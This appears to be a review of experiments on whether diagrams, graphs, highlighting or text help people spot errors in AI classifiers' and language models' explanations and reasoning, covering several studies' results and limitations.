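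Two thirds of the practitioners found faults. On average they identified 3.5 faults with suitable corrections, and the best identified seven. All but one preferred the visual explanations, because they could glance over several maps faster than they could read the text. But most knew little about birds, and they used the text to find out which part of the bird a map highlighted. They also moved between the formats to test their ideas. Some noticed a suspicious feature in a few maps and looked it up in the list, while others started from the list and checked individual images.

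A reviewer who has only saliency maps must look through many images to notice that a cactus keeps appearing, but "cactus" immediately looks odd in a written list of features for recognising a bird. Five practitioners used the overall lists this way to spot features such as cactus and water. Although text can itself require searching, it can also save reviewers from searching through many images by summarising them.

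Balayn and colleagues also saw the tools mislead people. Some practitioners assumed that whatever the maps highlighted for correct predictions was a sensible feature, which is how a cactus can go unnoticed. Until the researchers prompted them, many did not think to examine species that the classifier usually got right. One practitioner decided early on that the classifier relied too much on colour, found images that seemed to confirm it, and did not investigate further.

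No group saw only maps or only text, so the experiment can't show that people needed both. It does show what practitioners use each format for when they can choose between them.

### Separating format from content

Robbemond and colleagues came closest to holding the content constant. They had 375 people rate the credibility of claims from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. A control group saw only the claims. The other groups also received a system's assessment as text, audio, charts, charts with text, or charts with audio. Every version gave the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

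| Shown with the claim | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

Charts alone were not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.32), although they contained almost the same information as the text. Adding text to the charts raised the score by 11 points, while adding charts to the text raised it by about 2 points.

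The system's assessments always matched the truth, so the experiment could not test whether text is better for detecting errors. A higher score means only that people followed the system more closely. With a system that made mistakes, the same persuasiveness would produce over-reliance. The text and charts also differed slightly in content. The text began with the system's assessment of whether the claim was true, while readers of the charts had to work this out from a percentage. The charts were also not saliency maps, since they displayed evidence about a claim and did not mark parts of an input.

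Pafla and colleagues also compared visual and written explanations with similar content. One group saw the AI's answer highlighted in the passage, and another read a copy or paraphrase of the supporting sentence. Both formats direct the reader to much the same part of the passage and add almost nothing else. Compared with unaided reading, accuracy was 7.5 points lower with highlighting and 5 points lower with the written sentence. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but the two formats gave similar results when their content was similar. Many written explanations mostly repeat the source text. When Pafla and colleagues asked people to explain their answers in writing, 60 of the 82 responses mostly copied or paraphrased the passage.

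In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the map and the text differed in several ways. The text generator received the classifier's label before writing, so even when the label was wrong, it wrote what a radiologist might say in support of that finding. The text, written in the style of a medical report, was also more specific than a map can be. Kayser and colleagues suggest that its assertive or human-like tone may have caused the over-reliance. They also decline to compare correctness ratings between formats, because more specific information gives text more opportunities to be right or wrong.

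An experiment could separate these influences by varying format and content independently. For the photograph of the church that a classifier calls a lighthouse, the four versions might be:

| | As a picture | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Location only** | A red patch over the tower | "The upper left of the photograph influenced the label most." |
| **Location and claim** | An arrow to the top of the tower, labelled "lantern room" | "There is a lantern room at the top of the tower." |

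Kayser and colleagues compared saliency maps with written rationales, which differ in both their format and what they claim. An arrow on the image labelled "lantern room" would make the same claim as a sentence about a lantern room, but in a visual format. If the arrow misled people as often as the sentence, the claim would explain the errors rather than the format. If people caught more errors with the arrow, the format would matter too. There is reason to expect the second result, because the arrow puts the claim next to the place where the lantern room should be, so a reviewer can hardly read the label without looking there.

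The confound between format and content matters less to someone choosing between existing tools than to someone trying to improve an interface. A hospital that can buy either Grad-CAM maps or generated text will get the content along with the format, and Kayser and colleagues tested realistic examples of both. But if unsupported claims cause the over-reliance, an interface designer won't help reviewers by replacing the text with a picture that conveys the same claims, but might by limiting the text to what reviewers can check.

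## Model reasoning shown as a graph or as text

A *reasoning graph* is a diagram that shows a model's statements as nodes and the inferences between them as links. Software can draw one from a written rationale. Reasoning graphs allow a closer comparison of formats because they can contain the same claims as the text.

### From a written chain to a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use a problem about a bathroom floor to illustrate the conversion. The floor has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the task is to find its area in square feet. Suppose a model gives this solution:

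1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. In feet, the length is 120 ÷ 12 = 10.
5. The area is 5 × 120 = 600 square feet.

Step 5 is wrong because it multiplies feet by inches. It should use the 10 feet from step 4, which gives 50 square feet.

To make a graph, software first labels the parts of the text as given facts, calculations and results. Each quantity then becomes a node, with an arrow leading to it from every quantity that went into calculating it:

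| Node | Arrows come from |
|---|---|
| Width: 60 inches | 10 tiles, 6 inches |
| Width: 5 feet | Width: 60 inches |
| Length: 120 inches | 20 tiles, 6 inches |
| Length: 10 feet | Length: 120 inches |
| Area: 600 square feet | Width: 5 feet, Length: 120 inches |

In the graph, no arrow leaves "Length: 10 feet", though one should lead to the area. Someone reading the text instead would have to notice that the solution never uses the result of step 4.

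Other mistakes do not show in the shape of the graph. The model could have multiplied 60 by 120 to get 7,200 square inches, then divided by 12 and again arrived at 600 square feet. The division is wrong because a square foot contains 144 square inches, but the graph has the same shape as one for a correct solution. The reviewer has to check the calculation, as they would in the text. Theories of diagram reading predict this difference between faults in the links and faults inside a statement.

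### Four formats for the same arithmetic

Zhou and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the parts of 500 solutions to school maths problems. They then used a fixed template for each format to present the same steps as plain text, interactive text, pseudo-code (a simplified notation that resembles a computer program) and a graph.

Unlike the plain text, the three interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key quantities and gave each variable its own colour. The interactive text and the graph revealed the solution one step at a time, at the reader's pace.

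The analysis covered 125 students from two American universities, each of whom used one format to judge ten solutions of four to seven steps. Students who judged a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
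| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

According to Zhou and colleagues, students with each interactive format did significantly better than students with plain text, both at judging solutions and at identifying the faulty step. Students also rated the graph highest for satisfaction and for making errors easier to find.

### How far to trust the result

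Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, one for each type of error in the study. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people.

Overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the hit rate. The graph group's hit rate was between 84%, if everyone accepted the one right solution they saw, and 95%, if nobody did. The same reasoning puts the hit rate for plain text between 71% and 82%. So the graph group caught more errors, however they judged the right solutions. But these scores don't show how many more false alarms they raised, if any. With about 31 students in each group and one right solution per student, even a direct measurement of the false-alarm rate would be imprecise.

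The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing. A student who became readier to object without understanding the solution would have to guess which of four to seven steps was wrong, and would be right 14% to 25% of the time, so guessing can't account for a rise from 66% to 85%. Students may still have found it easier to name a step when the interface separated the steps, which could explain part of the gap between plain text and the other formats.

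The graph and the interactive text had the same side-by-side layout, summary, colours and step-by-step display, so comparing them is the fairest test of the graph itself. The graph group scored 5 points higher, but the difference was not significant. Most of the graph's advantage over plain text may therefore come from these shared features, which a designer could add to ordinary sentences.

The published statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, identifying faulty steps and time taken. Three measures would hardly ever produce identical results, so at least two are probably copying errors. The result for time is implausible in any case, because the group averages differ by at most 7 seconds, the standard deviations are between 36 and 41 seconds, and none of the comparisons between pairs of formats was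 significant. One follow-up test on faulty steps has a value of U = 300.8, which is impossible because U counts pairs of people, with ties as halves, and so must be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may still be right, but the claims of significance need checking against the data.

The experiment's nine error types included missing and contradictory steps as well as wrong calculations and unit conversions, so it could have tested whether graphs help more with faulty links than with faulty statements. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single type, and conclude that the benefit is general. But with about 31 judgements of each type per format, the experiment could detect only a very large difference.

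The task was also easy for these students, who had all taken maths beyond high school. They could work out the area of a bathroom floor themselves and compare answers, which a reviewer often can't do with a model's output.

### Graph and text from one argument map

Wang and colleagues included more right answers in their experiment and compared graphs with better-organised text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a puzzle and an answer, and had it build an *argument map*, a set of statements with links showing which ones support or count against others. GPT-5.4 then turned each map into a graph and a written rationale with headings and bullet points. Both were justifications written afterwards, because GPT-5.4 started from the answer.

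The graph shortened each statement and showed the full sentence when the reader pointed at it. Readers could also hide or open branches. These features came from sessions in which ten people tried an early version and complained that its nodes were full of text and its lines were confusing. One suggested limiting the graph to three or four layers, with three to five nodes in each.

The verbal puzzles included working out when someone could have visited a park, given where they were at other times of day. In the visual puzzles, people chose the picture that completed a pattern of shapes. Each participant saw 15 puzzles of one kind, with rationales in one format. They answered each puzzle, read the rationale and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

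The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points. Wang and colleagues report the exact figures, and the two approximate ones follow from their published interaction coefficients.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14.4 | about +11, not significant |
| Under-reliance | about +3, not significant | +18.6 |
| Wrong answers rejected and replaced with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |

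On verbal puzzles, the graph raised the hit rate far more than the false-alarm rate, so people seem to have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious. On visual puzzles, the hit rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose.

At these rates, a reviewer checking 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, would catch about three more errors on verbal puzzles with graphs than with text, and would reject about two more correct answers. On visual puzzles, the reviewer would miss about two more errors with graphs and reject about 15 more correct answers. Wang and colleagues say that graphs made flawed reasoning on the visual puzzles seem more credible than it should have, but the clearest effect was that people rejected more correct answers.

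Graphs helped more on hard verbal puzzles, where they reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2 points. They had no detectable benefit on easy verbal puzzles, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit.

The effect also varied with self-reported *need for cognition*, a person's tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Graphs reduced over-reliance more in people who scored higher on it, but also increased under-reliance more. This looks partly like a change in response bias, with these people more readily rejecting the model's output whether or not it was correct. Consistent with this, need for cognition did not significantly change the effect of graphs on the overall share of appropriate decisions.

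### Ratings and speed

Participants preferred the format with which they did worse in several ratings. On seven-point scales, people solving verbal puzzles rated graphs 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction and 0.72 lower for usability. People solving visual puzzles rated graphs 0.74 points higher than text for satisfaction and 0.99 higher for engagement. People found graphs more demanding than text on both kinds of puzzle.

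Participants' comments suggest why a useful graph might be unpopular. Among people who used graphs for verbal puzzles, 23% said their confidence in the design depended on whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One said that after finding a mistake, they no longer trusted the AI to answer correctly. A reviewer who has just caught an error may blame the interface for the unpleasant experience, even though it helped them find the error.

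Graphs made no difference to the time people took over verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, people took 28.2 seconds with graphs and 36.7 with text (p = 0.013). They also made worse decisions with graphs, so they may have needed the extra time for checking.

### Was it a mismatch between format and task?

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the graph and the evidence in visual puzzles. The argument in a verbal puzzle consists of statements and the links between them, which the graph displays directly. In a visual puzzle, the graph turns the evidence in the pictures into abstract statements, and the reader has to keep the pictures in mind while working through a separate diagram. People who used graphs for visual puzzles asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves, which fits this explanation.

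Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues expected graphs to help less with visual puzzles, but they did not predict that graphs would do harm. Puzzle difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause of the harm, because graphs made decisions worse on both easy and hard visual puzzles.

The written rationale also describes the pictures in words, so it has much the same mismatch between pictures and abstract statements as the graph. Of the 44 people whose comments on the written rationales for visual puzzles were analysed, 12 asked for visual overlays too. The mismatch can't by itself explain why people did worse with the graph than with the text.

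The graphs may do harm because their statements are shortened. In one example from the instructions to GPT-5.4, a sentence about left-hand shapes that cycle through medium, small and large becomes "left-shape sizes", "distribute-three" and "M, S, L". Someone comparing a rationale with a picture probably needs the full sentence but may not bother to open it. If so, a graph with complete sentences might do less harm.

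Coders also found that, among rationales for wrong answers, false or invented evidence was especially common in the visual puzzles, while false conclusions from valid evidence were most common in the verbal ones. The experiment's wrong rationales reflected this distribution. Graphs may therefore have helped with verbal puzzles because the faults were in the links between statements, not because the puzzles were verbal. This would fit the theory of diagrams and the inspection experiments, in which diagrams did little to help people find the faults on a checklist, most of which were inside statements. It would not explain why people rejected more right answers to visual puzzles.

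An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by planting both kinds of fault in both kinds of puzzle. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to one design, an argument map with condensed text, and warn against inferring that graphs are bad for visual tasks in general. A graph whose nodes contained the relevant parts of the picture might give a different result.

Experiments on formal logic are another reason not to assume that graphs suit all verbal reasoning. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies of logical proofs, three of which compared proofs drawn as trees with proofs written as text. Most participants preferred short trees. In the first study, which had 16 students, short trees had the best median rank for ease (1.5 out of 4) and long texts the worst (3.5). But measured understanding was no better with trees, and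 the studies found no evidence that people with different abilities need different formats. The proofs were sound, so the studies did not test error detection.

The first study also showed that prior knowledge can make the format irrelevant. It used medical statements, and some participants spotted the suspicious ones immediately, without looking at the proof. Alrabbaa and colleagues used invented words in later studies to prevent this. A reviewer who knows the subject may likewise recognise a false premise whether it appears in a sentence or a graph node.

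### Highlighting the facts in a written chain

A designer can also leave the reasoning as text and mark the connections in colour. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model first repeats the question with its key facts labelled, then labels the places in its answer that use those facts. The interface gives each fact and its later uses the same colour, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

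They tested the highlights on 63 students, who each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw highlighted answers, and the other saw answers from the same set with only the highlights removed. Half of the answers in the set were wrong.

| | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
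| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| d′, from the group averages | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c, from the group averages | +0.11 | +0.45 |

Highlights made people about a quarter faster and considerably more willing to accept answers. The lower d′ suggests that they also became somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though a d′ calculated from group averages is only approximate. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published standard deviations imply that chance could easily explain the gain in accuracy on right answers but is unlikely to explain the loss on wrong ones.

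Nguyen and colleagues report the results for right and wrong answers separately, and estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy on real sets of questions, where most answers are right. Based on the figures in the table, highlights raise overall accuracy only when fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a reviewer with highlights would make about three more correct decisions and save 25 minutes, but would catch five or six of the errors instead of seven. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights may create a false sense of reliability in fields such as medicine and law.

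The bathroom problem suggests how this could happen. The highlights would correctly connect "10", "20" and "6-inch" in the solution to the same facts in the question. The wrong step multiplies 5 feet by 120 inches, neither of which appears in the question, so it might have no highlight. A reviewer who followed the colours would find that the model had taken every fact accurately from the question, and might not check how it then used them.

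This result seems to conflict with the gains Zhou and colleagues found for interactive text, which used colour coding based partly on the same technique. Their format differed in other ways, such as showing one step at a time, which may keep readers from jumping between coloured phrases and skipping the rest. Their students also had no time limit, and may have become suspicious after finding so many wrong solutions. Nobody has tested colours and step-by-step display separately on a set of mostly right answers.

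Highlighting logical links hasn't reliably helped people learn from mathematical proofs either. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014) describes "e-proofs", which are on-screen proofs that highlight and explain the connections between their parts. Students who used one did no better on an immediate or a later test than students who read the same proof as ordinary text.

### Graphs of very long reasoning

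The solutions in the bathroom experiment had at most seven steps, while current models can write more than a hundred before answering. If a graph helps mainly by reducing searching, it should be more valuable for these long traces, though they are also much harder to draw clearly as graphs.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for traces of this length. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. One view places the steps along a line, with red arcs running from a suspected error to the later steps it affects. Another groups the steps into sections with short summaries, and a reader can select any step to see its premises and consequences.

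In one trial, a mathematics student examined a calculation with 97 steps. She selected the final answer, which the system had marked as affected by an earlier error, and followed the red links back to that error. The model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit in a subtraction but then did not reduce that digit. In plain text, she would have had to search the other steps for this connection.

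ReasonDiag also checks the steps automatically, by searching the web for evidence about factual claims and using a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. On 13 traces with errors marked by people, the checker found an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Chen and colleagues chose to accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer errors. Nearly half of the false alarms occurred because the checker misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. The links between steps can help here, because a reviewer who finds that the early step is correct can quickly dismiss the flags that followed from it.

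Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. These ratings are useful to designers, but they don't show that the graph improves error detection, because nobody used plain text for comparison and the automatic flags could explain any benefit.

In interviews, several participants said the graphs' links were too dense, and one said that with many crossing lines it was impossible to tell which nodes were connected. Participants could diagnose a factual error immediately when the system displayed evidence against it. A subtle logical error took longer, even after they had found the right node, because they still had to reconstruct the argument and compare it with the question.

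The graph's arrows can also be wrong. ReasonDiag's method for finding premises identified 90% of them in earlier tests by its developers. If it misses each premise independently, a step with three premises has only a 73% chance of receiving all its arrows. A missing arrow may mean that the model left a conclusion unsupported or that the software missed the support. The reviewer has to check the text, which ReasonDiag keeps beside the graph, to tell the difference.
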